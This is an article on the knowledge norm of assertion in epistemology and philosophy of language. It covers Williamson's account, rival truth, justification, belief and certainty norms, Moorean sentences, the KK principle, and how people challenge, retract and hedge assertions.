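# Knowledge and Assertion: The Knowledge Norm and Theories of What Knowledge Is For

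## What the knowledge norm of assertion says

The knowledge norm of assertion is the principle that people should assert only what they know. It is a topic in both epistemology, the study of knowledge, and the philosophy of language. The idea is older, but the current debate goes back to Timothy Williamson's *Knowing and asserting* (1996). Philosophers disagree about whether the principle fits how people talk and whether it could help explain why people have a concept of knowledge.

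Ordinary exchanges make the principle plausible. Suppose two people are standing on a station platform, and one remarks that the 8.15 is running late. If the other replies "You don't know that!", this counts as an objection, even though the first speaker was talking about a train and never mentioned anyone's knowledge. Saying "I never said I knew it, I only said it was late" doesn't answer it. In *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, Benton ranks "You don't know that!" as the most aggressive of the usual challenges, because it flatly rejects the speaker's authority to make the claim. Gentler challenges can be just as effective. In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri recalls a conversation in which a woman made him stop short simply by asking how he knew.

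### Assertion, knowledge and luck

To assert something is to claim that it is so, normally with an unqualified declarative sentence such as "Oranges are citruses". A speaker can utter a sentence without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", where the speaker utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. Guesses and lines spoken on stage are not assertions either.

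Knowledge is harder to define, but two of its features are fairly uncontroversial. It is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. If the 8.15 turns out to be on time, nobody knew that it was late. Knowledge also takes more than being right, since a lucky guesser does not know. It is natural to think that the guesser lacks justification, or good enough reason for the belief. Justification, as most philosophers use the word, is not factive, because good reasons sometimes support a false belief.

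In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that justified true belief is not always knowledge. Suppose someone walks into a café, looks at the clock and concludes that it is 4.35. It is 4.35, but the clock stopped several days ago. The person has a good reason for the belief, but it is true only by luck, and most philosophers deny that the person knows the time. Cases like this are called Gettier cases.

Philosophers then tried for decades to repair the definition. Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2002; first published in 2000), suggests that there may be no correct definition to find. Something must be coloured to be red, but no one can complete "red = coloured + X" without using the idea of red again, and the same may be true of "knowledge = true belief + X". The knowledge norm therefore uses the concept of knowledge without defining it.

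### One schema, several norms

Williamson's starting point is a schema with a gap in it:

One must: assert p only if p has C.

Here p is whatever the speaker claims, and C is some property to be filled in. Some choices of C concern only the facts, others the speaker's relation to them. Four choices have dominated the discussion:

- **Knowledge norm:** one must assert p only if one knows p. This is Williamson's own choice.
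- **Truth norm:** one must assert p only if p is true. Matthew Weiner and Daniel Whiting have defended versions of it.
- **Justification norm:** one must assert p only if one has good enough reason to believe p. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey do not require the speaker actually to hold the belief; Jonathan Kvanvig does.
- **Belief norm:** one must assert p only if one believes p.

Jason Stanley has also proposed a certainty norm, which is usually taken to be stricter than the knowledge norm. The café example shows how the main four norms differ. In each case below, the speaker tells a friend, "It's 4.35."

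| Situation | Knowledge norm | Truth norm | Justification norm | Belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clock works, and it is 4.35 | met | met | met | met |
| The clock stopped at 4.35, and by luck it is 4.35 | broken | met | met | met |
| The clock stopped at 4.35, and it is really 5.10 | broken | broken | met | met |
| There is no clock; the speaker has a groundless conviction, and it is 4.35 | broken | met | broken | met |
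| The speaker thinks it is 5.10 and says 4.35 to mislead, but it is 4.35 | broken | met | broken | broken |

The two stopped-clock rows are the biggest problem for the knowledge norm, since many people see nothing wrong with what the speaker says. The last two rows are a problem for the truth norm, which on its own permits a baseless claim or an attempted lie as long as it is true.

### What the norm forbids

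Let Ap stand for "one asserts p", Kp for "one knows p", and O for "one must". The knowledge norm is then

O(Ap → Kp).

In words, Williamson reads the rule as "One must ((assert p) only if one knows p)", and Garcia Carpintero brackets it in the same way. The brackets show that the obligation covers the whole conditional, so the formula is equivalent to O¬(Ap ∧ ¬Kp). The norm therefore rules out only the combination of asserting p and failing to know it. A speaker can comply either by knowing p or by not asserting it.

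Two similar formulas misstate the norm. O(Kp → Ap) would oblige people to announce everything they know, which nobody believes. The mistake in Ap → O(Kp) is subtler. It implies that a person who has just said that the 8.15 train is late now has a duty to know it, and could perhaps meet that duty by checking the departures board. On the knowledge norm, any fault lay in speaking without knowing, and checking afterwards does not undo it.

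The formula also leaves open whether knowing p is *enough* to make asserting it proper. Turri calls a schema weak if it gives only a necessary condition for proper assertion, and strong if it also gives a sufficient one, so O(Ap → Kp) is weak. Williamson's full account adds that an assertion that satisfies the rule is correct in one important sense, whatever else is wrong with it. A critic could reject this addition and still accept the norm.

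Knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known, so the knowledge norm implies the truth norm. If knowing involves believing, the knowledge norm implies the belief norm too. Its defenders therefore accept that false and insincere assertions are faulty, but disagree with defenders of the other norms about which requirement is basic. Defenders of the truth norm hold that speakers need evidence because evidence is how they avoid saying false things. Williamson instead derives the demand for truth from the demand for knowledge. He also thinks the knowledge norm accounts for what is right in the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who told speakers to try to say what is true, and not to say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

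### A norm that other considerations can outweigh

The knowledge norm is meant to be specific to assertion, applying to assertions because they are assertions. Many other standards for assertions, such as politeness and relevance, also apply to questions and gestures. Even a similar act such as conjecturing has a laxer standard, since it is acceptable to conjecture something that is merely more likely than not.

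The "must" is not moral either. Williamson compares asserting without knowing to giving an order without the authority to give it. Whether that is wicked, trivial or admirable depends on the circumstances.

An assertion can therefore satisfy the norm and still be wrong to make, all things considered, or break the norm and be right to make. A guest who tells a nervous pianist at the interval that the first half was dull may know that it was, but should still have kept quiet. So should someone who gives away a secret after promising to keep it. A lie that saves a life, by contrast, breaks the norm and is the right thing to say. In Williamson's own example, a friend has moments to catch a train, and the speaker shouts "That is your train", aware that it is only probably the right one. Urgency justifies the shout, but the shout still breaks the norm, much as urgency might justify bad grammar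 in a foreign language without making the grammar correct. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, observes that all parties accept that norms of assertion can give way, for instance when someone's life is at stake. Hard cases are more difficult to interpret, because an intuition that a speaker "did the right thing" may reflect the overall verdict and not the norm.

### Representing oneself, being obliged, and defining assertion

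"Assertion requires knowledge" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is the representation thesis, that whoever asserts p represents themselves as knowing p. It describes what speakers convey, and little follows from it about what they are obliged to do. Benton compares assertion to a request for the salt, which represents the speaker as wanting the salt. A request can convey that want even if no special rule forbids asking for salt one does not want.

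The knowledge norm adds the obligation to know what one asserts. If the norm holds, it offers an explanation of the representation thesis. *Knowledge Norms*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that people who take part in a practice whose rule everyone grasps thereby present themselves as following the rule. But the thesis can be defended without the norm. Peter van Elswyk, for example, derives it from the meaning of declarative sentences. Peter Pagin and others object that the representation thesis, combined with the general moral rule against misleading people, explains whatever the norm explains about conversation equally well. I think this objection dismisses the norm too quickly only if some faulty assertions mislead nobody, so a defender of the norm has to find some.

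Williamson goes further and holds that the knowledge norm is a constitutive rule, one that makes assertion the act it is, roughly as the rules of chess make chess. An utterance is an assertion because it is subject to the rule, whether or not it follows the rule. If breaking the rule stopped an utterance from being an assertion, lying would be impossible. Many who accept the norm do not claim that it is constitutive. Turri treats it as a rule that keeps the practice of assertion going, Ernest Sosa treats it as a standard for good performance, and Benton defends it while staying neutral on what kind of norm it is. An argument that assertion has no defining rule would therefore not refute their positions.

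### From Moore to Williamson

The representation thesis came first. G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd although it could easily be true. In notebooks published in 1962, he explained the absurdity by claiming that in asserting p "you imply, though you don't assert, that you know that p". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Max Black's 1952 paper among the sources of the thesis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him only with the weaker idea that speakers represent themselves as *believing* what they assert.

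Peter Unger stated the thesis explicitly in *Ignorance* (1975) and supported it with the observation that "How do you know?" is almost always a fair response to an assertion. The book also defends scepticism, which makes the thesis uncomfortable, because if people know next to nothing, nearly everyone who asserts anything misrepresents their own position. Slote argued in *Assertion and belief* (1980; often dated 1979) that speakers cannot cancel the implication that they know what they assert. Someone who says "John took off his shoes and sat down" suggests an order of events, but can cancel that suggestion by adding "though not in that order". Adding "though I don't know that he did" sounds strained by comparison.

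Williamson's 1996 paper turned this description of speakers into a rule for them. He granted that assertion might have no constitutive rules, but proposed assuming that it does and seeing how much that explains. A revised version became a chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, as part of a larger programme of using knowledge to explain other things instead of trying to explain knowledge.

### Why ask what knowledge is for?

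That programme had to overcome a suspicion that the concept of knowledge is dispensable. A traveller who correctly believes that the 8.15 is late seems able to plan the morning just as well as one who knows it, and philosophers can talk about evidence, probability and justification instead. Williamson reports that he was at first tempted to think the notion of knowledge did not matter very much, because attempts to define it had failed. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he recalls a 1990 conference at which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett said that he had worked his whole career without using the concept of knowledge, and advised Williamson to do the same.

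A theory of what knowledge is for should explain what people would lose by taking Bennett's advice. It has to identify a purpose that the concept of knowledge serves better than the concept of true belief or justified belief would. Assertion is a reasonable place to look, because people make assertions constantly and depend on one another's for most of what they think. If the knowledge norm is in force, speakers need some ability to tell knowing from not knowing, both to decide when to speak and to decide when to object. Alternatively, the norm may have grown out of an earlier need to pick out people who can be relied on for the truth, whom Edward Craig calls good informants. Both explanations depend on the norm being real. If people hold one another only to truth, or only to good reasons, then assertion gives them no special need for the concept of knowledge.

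## Sentences that sound contradictory

Like Moore's remark about barking dogs, "It is raining but I don't know that it is" sounds like a contradiction but could be true. If it is raining and a man in a windowless office doesn't know it, the sentence is true of him. His colleague can say "It's raining but he doesn't know it" without sounding odd. The man can even suppose the same thing about himself, as in "If it's raining and I don't know it, my washing is getting wet." The sentence sounds absurd only when he asserts it outright. Philosophers call such sentences Moorean.

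Unlike a Moorean sentence, a real contradiction can't be supposed any more than it can be asserted. Benton's example is "This is a square but not a shape". The trouble with a Moorean sentence therefore seems to come from asserting it, so a theory of assertion ought to explain it.

### Why nobody can know their own Moorean sentence

Williamson's explanation is that the speaker could not know what the sentence says. Let p be "it is raining" and Kp "the speaker knows p", and suppose that the speaker does know the whole sentence:

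1. K(p ∧ ¬Kp), the supposition.
2. Kp ∧ K¬Kp, because whoever knows a conjunction knows each half.
3. Kp ∧ ¬Kp, because knowledge is factive, so K¬Kp implies ¬Kp.

Line 3 is a contradiction, so the supposition is false. The sentence may be true of the man in the office, but he can't know that it is, because if he learned that it was raining, the other half of the sentence would be false. Anyone who asserts the sentence therefore breaks the knowledge norm, whether or not it is raining.

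"It is raining but I don't believe that it is" needs one further assumption, that knowing implies believing. Writing Bp for "the speaker believes p":

1. K(p ∧ ¬Bp), the supposition.
2. Kp ∧ K¬Bp, splitting the conjunction.
3. Bp ∧ ¬Bp, because Kp implies Bp and K¬Bp implies ¬Bp.

"It is raining but I believe that it isn't" is harder to explain. In *Assertion and Its Many Norms*, Williams distinguishes saying that one believes the opposite of p, as this speaker does, from denying that one believes p. Here the same steps lead only to Bp ∧ B¬p, and holding such conflicting beliefs is irrational but possible. To reach a contradiction, a defender of the knowledge norm has to add that nobody knows p while believing its opposite.

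Breaking a rule also isn't enough to make a speaker sound absurd. Someone who says that the 8.15 is late when it is on time breaks the knowledge norm too, but sounds normal. The difference must be that a Moorean sentence makes the breach obvious to anyone who understands it. Benton explains the absurdity with the representation thesis, on which the first half of the sentence presents the speaker as knowing that it is raining. The second half then denies that the speaker knows this. But this explanation works whether or not a norm underlies the thesis.

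### What the rival norms have to add

The truth norm alone can't explain why the sentence sounds odd, because the sentence may be true. The justification norm can't explain it alone either. If Jp means that the speaker has good enough reason to believe p, then J(p ∧ ¬Kp) gives Jp ∧ J¬Kp, but no contradiction follows. For example, someone with one ticket in an enormous lottery has excellent reason to think both that the ticket lost and that they don't know it lost. Defenders of the justification norm therefore need a further premise.

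Kvanvig supplies the extra premise that if people have good reason to believe p, and know that they believe it, then they have good reason to believe that they *know* p. As Williams sets out the argument, a speaker who asserts "p but I don't know that p" asserts both halves. To comply with Kvanvig's norm, the speaker must believe p for good reason. Sincere speakers know what they believe, so by the extra premise this speaker has good reason to believe "I know that p". Nobody can have good enough reason for two openly contradictory beliefs, so the speaker doesn't have good enough reason to believe "I don't know that p" and violates the norm by asserting it.

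Williams rejects the premise, because someone who sees dark clouds gathering may have good reason to believe that it will soon rain while realising that the evidence falls short of what knowledge takes. But this example seems to miss Kvanvig's version of the norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kvanvig requires justification that would be strong enough for knowledge if the belief were true and the situation were not a Gettier case. The cloud-watcher's evidence is weaker than that, so the norm forbids even the plain forecast "It will rain soon". Kvanvig's explanation still holds, although it uses the idea of knowledge to say how much justification is enough.

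Douven and Lackey have fewer ways to explain the oddity, because their norms do not require belief. Douven argues that Moorean sentences sound odd because they are rare, since people with good enough reason for a belief nearly always think they know it. Benton replies that rarity would only make the sentences surprising. "Beyoncé is a vegetarian chipmunk" is also surprising, but the listener knows exactly what the speaker has claimed. A listener who hears a Moorean sentence about rain doesn't know whether to fetch an umbrella. This reply seems right, and it greatly weakens the rarity explanation.

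Lackey's norm has particular trouble explaining what is wrong with saying "p, but I don't believe that p". It permits a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds to tell a class that humans evolved from earlier species, since the evidence is good. It gives no reason why the teacher shouldn't add "but I don't believe it", since the teacher has good reason to think that true too. Lackey supplements the norm with a general requirement not to say what one can expect to mislead. The first half of the teacher's remark might mislead the class about the teacher's beliefs, but the second half immediately corrects the mistake, so the remark as a whole doesn't seem misleading.

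A more serious rival is Fawell's proposal, in *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK*, that people should assert p only if they *believe* that they know p. A speaker who follows this rule and asserts a Moorean sentence has to believe both that they know it is raining and that they know they don't know it, which no reasonable person believes. Williamson conceded that a rule of this kind explains much of the same evidence, but thought it a poor candidate for the rule that makes assertion what it is. The concession is important because Moorean sentences show that speakers shouldn't present themselves as not knowing what they say, but not that they must actually know it. Someone who reads a stopped clock, believes that they know the time, and states it complies with Fawell's rule but breaks Williamson's.

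The problem may not be specific to assertion. Fawell notes that a person who silently thinks "It is raining, but I know that I don't know that it is" is already open to criticism. Perhaps people should *believe* only what they know, and the requirement extends to assertions because they express beliefs. Some defenders of the belief norm, including Frank Hindriks and Kent Bach, hold roughly this view.

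### Tsohatzidis's counterexamples

In *Three Problems for the Knowledge Rule of Assertion*, Tsohatzidis argues that Williamson's derivation rules out asserting some sentences that sound fine. Suppose Helen Wilson has amnesia and thinks she is somebody else. She says, "It is five o'clock and Helen Wilson doesn't know that it is." This sounds fine, but when she says it, it is true in exactly the same circumstances as "It is five o'clock and I don't know that it is", which sounds absurd. She can't know that either sentence is true, because if she knows that it is five o'clock, then Helen Wilson knows it.

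The same thing can happen without amnesia. Tsohatzidis imagines Williamson hiding his name from strangers who might harm him. They ask whether the Bodleian Library is closed and whether Timothy Williamson knows that it is. He answers that it is closed and that Timothy Williamson doesn't know it, and his answer doesn't sound odd to the strangers.

Both stories refute the claim that a Moorean sentence sounds absurd *because* asserting it must break the rule. They don't count against the more careful explanation that it sounds absurd because listeners can see the breach. Helen breaks the rule without being able to notice, much like someone who reads a stopped clock. Williamson's answer is a lie, and it works because the strangers don't know whom he is talking about. A friend who overheard him would find it very strange. Tsohatzidis doubts that anyone could make the knowledge rule sensitive to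 the word "I" without being arbitrary, but on this explanation the rule doesn't need changing, since "I" matters because it lets everyone see who lacks the knowledge.

Tsohatzidis also offers first-person sentences that seem acceptable. Someone reasons that gullible people get lied to without knowing it, admits to being gullible, and concludes, "people lie to me and I don't know that they do". This probably isn't a real Moorean sentence, because the speaker does know that people lie to them, just not which remarks are lies. If the speaker mentions a particular lie, as in "Ann lied to me this morning and I don't know that she did", the sentence sounds absurd again.

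Tsohatzidis gives a different example that is harder to dismiss. He imagines a philosopher who holds that nobody has free will and that human biology prevents anyone from ever knowing this. The philosopher concludes, "my future actions are predetermined and I don't know that they are". Williams adds a religious believer who affirms that God exists while holding that nobody can know it, and someone who says that the trains are running and then continues, "But don't quote me, I don't know it for a fact."

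In an example of Weiner's, Captain Aubrey, who has long experience of fighting the French navy, watches some French ships manoeuvre and says that they will attack at nightfall. When his lieutenant asks how he knows, Aubrey says that he doesn't *know*, as nobody has intercepted their orders, but his prediction is that they will. Benton replies that Aubrey retreats from his original claim by saying "my prediction is", and that the blunter "I don't know that they'll attack at nightfall, but they will" sounds quite bad. Williams thinks that even the blunter sentence is acceptable if Aubrey stresses "know" and has already explained that nobody can know the future.

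The phrase "for a fact", like the stress on "know", suggests that the speaker is denying an especially demanding sort of knowledge and may still have the ordinary sort. That explains the trains example and perhaps the Aubrey one. It doesn't explain the examples of the philosopher and the believer, whose theories rule out ordinary knowledge too. A defender of the norm has to say that these two break it, and that their listeners tolerate this because they understand the theory behind the remark. Williamson's statement that something is wrong with *any* assertion of this form is therefore too strong as a description of how such sentences sound. Williams concludes that speakers need knowledge when they inform someone, as when a chemistry teacher tells a class that lithium is an alkali metal, but not for every assertion.

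### Not knowing whether one knows

"It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is" sounds bad as well, and here Williamson's derivation gets stuck:

1. K(p ∧ ¬KKp), the supposition.
2. Kp ∧ K¬KKp, splitting the conjunction.
3. Kp ∧ ¬KKp, by factivity.

Line 3 describes someone who knows that it is raining without knowing that they know it. This is a contradiction only if anyone who knows p also knows that they know it, a claim called the KK principle. David Sosa (not Ernest Sosa) objected in 2009 that the knowledge norm explains the simpler Moorean sentence but not this one, unless its defenders accept the controversial KK principle. Several philosophers have instead argued that there is reason to accept KK because it would explain why the sentence sounds bad.

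Fawell argues that the sentence gives KK little support. A vacuum-cleaner salesman who knows how many colours his machines come in may never have asked himself whether he knows. He may then have no belief on that question, and so not know that he knows. More controversially, an anxious student who has learnt her history may get every answer right in an exam while thinking she is guessing.

Supporters of KK often retreat to a weaker principle, that anyone who knows p is *in a position to know* that they know it. The salesman would only have to reflect. But from line 3, the weaker principle yields only "the speaker is in a position to know that they know p, and doesn't know that they know it", which is not a contradiction. Adding that the speaker has now considered the question doesn't help, because a person can consider a question with excellent evidence and still form no belief, or form one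 by reading tea leaves. So only the implausibly strong form of KK explains the oddity.

Defenders of the knowledge norm don't need KK. In *Dubious Objections from Iterated Conjunctions*, Benton distinguishes complying with the norm from having good reason to think that one complies. Someone who asserts p while professing not to know whether they know it may comply, but only carelessly. Similarly, a cook who serves wild mushrooms without knowing whether they are safe is careless even if they turn out to be safe. Williamson makes a similar point about speech acts in general. It is odd for an officer to say "Halt! I don't believe I have the authority to order you to", even if the officer does have the authority.

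Fawell thinks that both replies leave cases out. Benton's covers speakers who have suspended judgement about whether they know, but a person might say "I don't know whether I know" while believing that they do. Williamson adds that the second half of the sentence defeats the speaker's aim of getting others to rely on the first, but some speakers have no such aim. Fawell's own explanation uses the rule that speakers should believe that they know what they assert:

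1. The speaker asserts p ∧ ¬KKp.
2. To follow the rule, the speaker must believe K(p ∧ ¬KKp).
3. A rational speaker who believes this also believes that they know each half, Kp ∧ K¬KKp.
4. Writing q for Kp, this is the belief that q ∧ K¬Kq, or "q, but I know that I don't know q".

With a little thought, the speaker could see that the belief in line 4 can never amount to knowledge. The gaps Fawell finds in the other replies seem fairly small, since a listener who hears "I don't know whether I know" will normally assume the speaker has no view. Either way, Sosa's objection loses most of its force. *Doubting Assertion* also concludes that the objection does not seriously threaten the knowledge norm, though it rejects a defence that Martin Montminy offered. But all the replies rely on what speakers think about their own knowledge, so the sentence gives no extra reason to prefer Williamson's rule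 to Fawell's.

### Not being certain

"It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" is a bigger problem for the knowledge norm. If people can know things without being certain of them, then a speaker could know this whole sentence, and the norm would not forbid asserting it. Williamson points out that there is nothing wrong with adding that one isn't absolutely certain by Descartes's standards, but this doesn't explain why the ordinary "I'm not certain" sounds bad.

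The certainty norm is an attempt to explain it. Its defenders distinguish feeling certain (subjective certainty) from something being certain given one's information (epistemic certainty). Vollet (2020), in *Certainty and Assertion*, illustrates the difference with televised poker. A player bets confidently, and the audience can see that her hand is the best. She may feel certain that it is, but it isn't certain given the information she has.

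Stanley's norm is that people should assert only what is epistemically certain for them. On his definition, p is certain for someone who knows p, or is in a position to know it, on evidence that gives the highest degree of justification for believing it. He thinks the norm explains whatever the knowledge norm explains, because it demands more. He also suggests that rational people trying to follow the norm will assert only what they feel certain of.

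Vollet's version is less strict. It requires justification that can be stronger than knowledge needs but weaker than absolute certainty needs, and the threshold depends on the conversation. A passenger who has just landed and can see the runway may say it is certain that the plane is on the ground. In a class on scepticism, a student looking at a table may truly say it isn't certain that the table is there. Vollet finds it more plausible that "certain" shifts with context than that "know" does, because "certain" comes in degrees. For example, people say they are sure they have hands but even more certain that they exist.

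Vollet has good reason not to make the *feeling* of certainty the basic requirement. If it were, a man whose guru has convinced him that he is a cabbage would be entitled to say "I am a cabbage", and people could become entitled to assert more by becoming more dogmatic. Vollet instead holds that people should feel certain of exactly those things that are certain for them, at least once they consider the question. A speaker who asserts p without feeling certain of it therefore makes one of two mistakes. Either p is certain for them and they should feel certain of it, or it isn't and they shouldn't have asserted it.

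### Is being sure the basic requirement?

Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, object that this misidentifies the fault. Suppose that Holmes has shared all his evidence with Watson, and the evidence makes it certain that the butler is guilty. Watson still isn't sure, but he tells people that the butler did it. He is being insincere, because he presents himself as sure when he isn't, and this is a fault beyond his failure to become sure.

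They therefore propose two basic norms: assert p only if you are sure that p, and be sure that p only if you know that p. They mean "sure" in the everyday sense in which people are sure of their own names, which doesn't require ruling out every possible doubt. The two norms explain both kinds of odd sentence. Nobody can know "p, but I don't know that p" about themselves, so a speaker who asserts it is either unsure of it, breaking the first norm, or sure of something they don't know, breaking the second. A speaker who is sure of the whole of "p, but I'm not sure that p" is sure of p. That makes the second half false, so they too are sure of something they don't know.

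The argument for putting sureness first is that people can know something without being sure of it. Jones once read that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. Years later, remembering the date from that reading, he says, "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1066." Smith is looking at a red wall in ordinary light, but has some suspicion that it is a white wall in red light. Goodman and Holguín hold that both know, because Jones remembers the date and Smith sees that the wall is red, but that neither should flatly assert what they know, which the knowledge norm can't explain.

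*Asserting, Knowing and Being Sure* (*Philosophy*, 2025) defends the older view that knowing implies being sure and that the requirement to be sure follows from the requirement to know. It argues that the two cases lack crucial details. If Jones's memory is as faint as his answer suggests, he doesn't remember the date. If it is strong and reliable, he may be sure without realising it. Even if he does know, he doesn't take himself to know, so asserting the date would be reckless. Smith would lose her knowledge if she had a serious reason to suspect red light, and without such a reason she *should* have no suspicion at all.

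Knowing something doesn't seem to require being sure of it, because people often have doubts they shouldn't have. Someone who locked the front door a minute ago, and remembers turning the key, may still go back to check. It seems natural to say that this person knows the door is locked but isn't sure. Stanley noticed that "I know it, although I'm not sure of it" sounds much worse than "They know it, but they aren't sure of it". If knowing implied being sure, both sentences should sound terrible.

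The 2025 paper has a better reply to the claim that the two norms together produce a knowledge norm for assertion. Suppose a doctor should ideally give a patient the better of two medicines both today and tomorrow, and must never mix the two. If she mistakenly gives the worse one today, it doesn't follow that she should give the better one tomorrow. Similarly, a person who is already unreasonably sure of p has broken the norm on being sure, but may fully comply with the norm on assertion by asserting p. Williamson had raised a related objection to Goodman and Holguín, that their view may find nothing wrong with such an assertion *as an assertion*. They accept this and say that the contrary intuition is weak. "I'm sure the train is late, although all my evidence suggests that it isn't" sounds about as bad as a Moorean sentence, yet a speaker could know it to be true.

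In standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, O(A → B) and O(B → C) imply O(A → C), so the derivation does go through. The paper answers that the same logic has an absurd consequence. People ought to keep their promises. If they did, nobody could know that they had broken one, so by the two norms they ought not to be sure of it, and so ought never to admit it. But in that logic the knowledge norm has the same consequence even without norms about being sure, so the absurdity counts against the logic and not against Goodman and Holguín in particular.

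Their explanation of the odd sentences doesn't depend on the derivation, because anyone who asserts "p, but I don't know that p" still breaks one norm or the other. The older view also has problems, as the 2025 paper admits. It needs the contentious premise that knowing implies being sure, and it needs some restriction on deriving one requirement from another, since a duty to help a friend doesn't seem to create a duty to breathe. If the person who goes back to check the door knows that it is locked but shouldn't flatly say so, the case refutes Williamson's further claim that satisfying the norm makes an assertion correct, but not the norm itself.

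## How people question, hedge and defend assertions

People rarely say "It is raining but I don't know that it is" outside philosophy, but they often ask for assertions, challenge them and hedge them. Defenders of the knowledge norm argue that the best explanation of these habits is that assertions require knowledge. Critics think people would behave in much the same way if assertions required only good reasons, or only belief.

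### Asking for an answer

When a visitor asks a receptionist, "Do you know what time the meeting is?", the visitor wants to be told the time, so the receptionist says "Half past two," even though "Yes" would answer the literal question. Turri, in *Evidence and Argument*, compares the question to "Can you pass the salt?", which literally asks about an ability but is used as a request. If people may assert only what they know, then asking whether the receptionist knows the time is a way of asking whether the receptionist may state it.

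The salt example also suggests a simpler explanation. "Can you pass the salt?" works because nobody can pass salt they can't reach, not because of a special rule about passing salt. Similarly, a visitor who wants the right time has reason to look for someone who knows it, whatever the rule for assertions is. Benton adds that "Do you have any idea what time the meeting is?" invites a guess. So a visitor can ask for knowledge or just a guess, but this doesn't settle what a flat answer requires.

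The receptionist might instead say, "Sorry, I don't know." This is an acceptable response even though the visitor asked about a meeting, not about the receptionist. Turri thinks it is relevant because the visitor learns from it that the receptionist lacks the authority to answer. The receptionist could also convey this by saying "I can't say" or "I can't tell," where Turri takes "can" to express permission. When God asks Cain where Abel is, Cain replies "I know not" in the King James Bible and "I cannot tell" in the Geneva Bible.

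But "can" may express ability here. Someone who squints at a distant clock and says "I can't tell what time it is" means they can't make it out. And people who don't know the time usually have no answer to offer, so "I don't know" would be relevant under almost any norm. The better evidence comes from people who do have an opinion and still say, "I don't know, but my guess is half past two." If an opinion were enough for a flat assertion, they could have just said, "It's half past two."

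### Challenging an assertion

When someone says that it is raining, a listener can ask "How do you know?", ask more sharply "Do you know that?", or object "You don't know that!" Benton and Turri argue that each challenge is stronger than the last because the first only hints that the speaker may lack the authority to make the assertion, the second openly questions that authority, and the third denies it. Even young children challenge adults with "How you know dat?" Turri points out that claiming knowledge also works as a defence. A speaker accused of being in no position to say something can reply "Yes I am, I know it's true", and it would be obtuse to answer that this missed the point.

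Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, suggests that "How do you know?" is only a request for reasons, since good reasons satisfy the person who asks it. If the speaker answers "I've just come in, and it's pouring", nobody says, "Those are excellent reasons, but how do you *know*?" However, a listener who accepts the answer will normally conclude that the speaker knows it is raining, and so has nothing more to ask. Both supporters and opponents of the knowledge norm would therefore expect this exchange.

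A more developed rival explanation comes from Smith (2022), in *Two accounts of assertion*, which defends a norm requiring justified belief. A shopper says that a couch is red, and a friend points out that a red light is shining on it. The shopper now has reason to distrust how the couch looks, and so is no longer justified in believing that it is red. Philosophers call information that removes a justification in this way a defeater. Smith argues that "I don't know that p" is always a defeater for a justified belief in p, because if the shopper doesn't know that the couch is red, something must be wrong with the lighting, the shopper's eyesight or some other ground for the belief. If Jp now means "the speaker justifiably believes p", the principle is

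J¬Kp → ¬Jp.

So if a friend convinces the shopper that they don't know the couch is red, the shopper loses the right to say that it is, even if assertion requires only justified belief. The earlier lottery example looks like a counterexample, but Smith replies that long odds alone don't justify believing that a ticket lost.

Smith can also explain why "You don't know that!" is such a common objection. The remark about the red light works only if the shopper judged the colour by looking, and would achieve nothing if they had read it in a catalogue. "That's not true" works whatever the shopper's grounds are, but commits the friend to the couch being some other colour. "You don't know that!" also works whatever the grounds are, without committing the friend to a different colour.

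People challenge assertions with "Are you sure?" as naturally as with "Do you know that?", as Vollet and other defenders of a certainty norm would expect. But they don't seem to require *absolute* certainty. In an example from *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst 2022), Susanne says that her car is around the corner, admits that she isn't absolutely, completely certain of it, and stands by what she said, which sounds reasonable. In Benton's example, a speaker says that it is raining, is asked how they know, and gives the baffling reply that they don't know, but it's still raining. The contrast counts against a norm of absolute certainty, but not against a requirement to be sure in the everyday sense, because "No, I'm not sure, but it's still raining" is nearly as baffling.

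### Taking an assertion back

Smith thinks the way people retract assertions favours the justification norm. Once the shopper hears about the red light, they may say, "OK, I might be wrong about the colour." This withdraws the claim from then on, but it doesn't admit that making it was a mistake, as "I should never have said that" would. If the friend insists that the shopper should never have said it, the shopper can protest, "How was I supposed to know about the lighting?"

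The protest is correct on the justification norm, because the shopper's belief was justified until the friend spoke. On the knowledge norm, the shopper broke the rule from the start, because the shopper never knew the colour. Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that the shopper had an excuse, but Smith expects the shopper to deny having done anything that needs excusing.

Smith also claims that, under the knowledge norm, people can't retract an assertion from now on without admitting that they were wrong to make it. Smith argues that the shopper would have to think "I knew it was red, but now I don't", which makes little sense. This claim seems too strong, because people can stop standing by an assertion without deciding whether they were entitled to make it, just as a driver can agree to move a car without admitting that it was illegally parked. The protest is better evidence, but how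 strong it is depends on whether people can break a rule without being to blame.

### Hedges and the redundant "I know"

A guest asked whether Jane is still at the party may hedge by saying, "She's gone, I think." In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) divide hedges into those that report a weak attitude, such as "I think" and "I suspect", and those that point to weak evidence, such as "apparently" and "perhaps". Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge reduces the speaker's responsibility and changes what listeners may believe on the speaker's word.

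Benton and van Elswyk add remarks about knowledge to hedged claims to find out what standard speakers back away from when they hedge. "She's gone, I think, but I don't know that she has" sounds natural. "Perhaps she's gone; indeed, I know she has" sounds bizarre, since a speaker who knows has no need to hedge. The knowledge norm explains both reactions.

But the test gives the same results for certainty. "She's gone, I think, but I'm not certain" is fine, and "Perhaps she's gone; indeed, I'm certain she has" is not. People also hedge for reasons that have little to do with weak evidence. Poldvere, Fuoli and Paradis (2016) describe a linguistic framework in which "I believe" marks the speaker's opinion as one of many possible ones. A manager who knows that a plan will fail might say "I think this could fail" just to let others speak.

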